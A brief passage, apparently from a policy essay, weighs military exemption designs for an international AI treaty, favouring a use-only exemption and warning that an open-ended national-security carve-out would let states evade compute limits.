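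Of these designs, an exemption for use would do the least damage, if it did not cover AI research. It would give armies most of what they now get from AI and keep large-scale training, the dangerous step, under inspection. If the leading powers refused that, a small fixed cap with confidential inspection would be next best, but it would need a nearly complete count of the world's chips. An open-ended exemption for "national security" would be much worse, because a state with millions of chips could label enough of them military to do everything the treaty prohibits.
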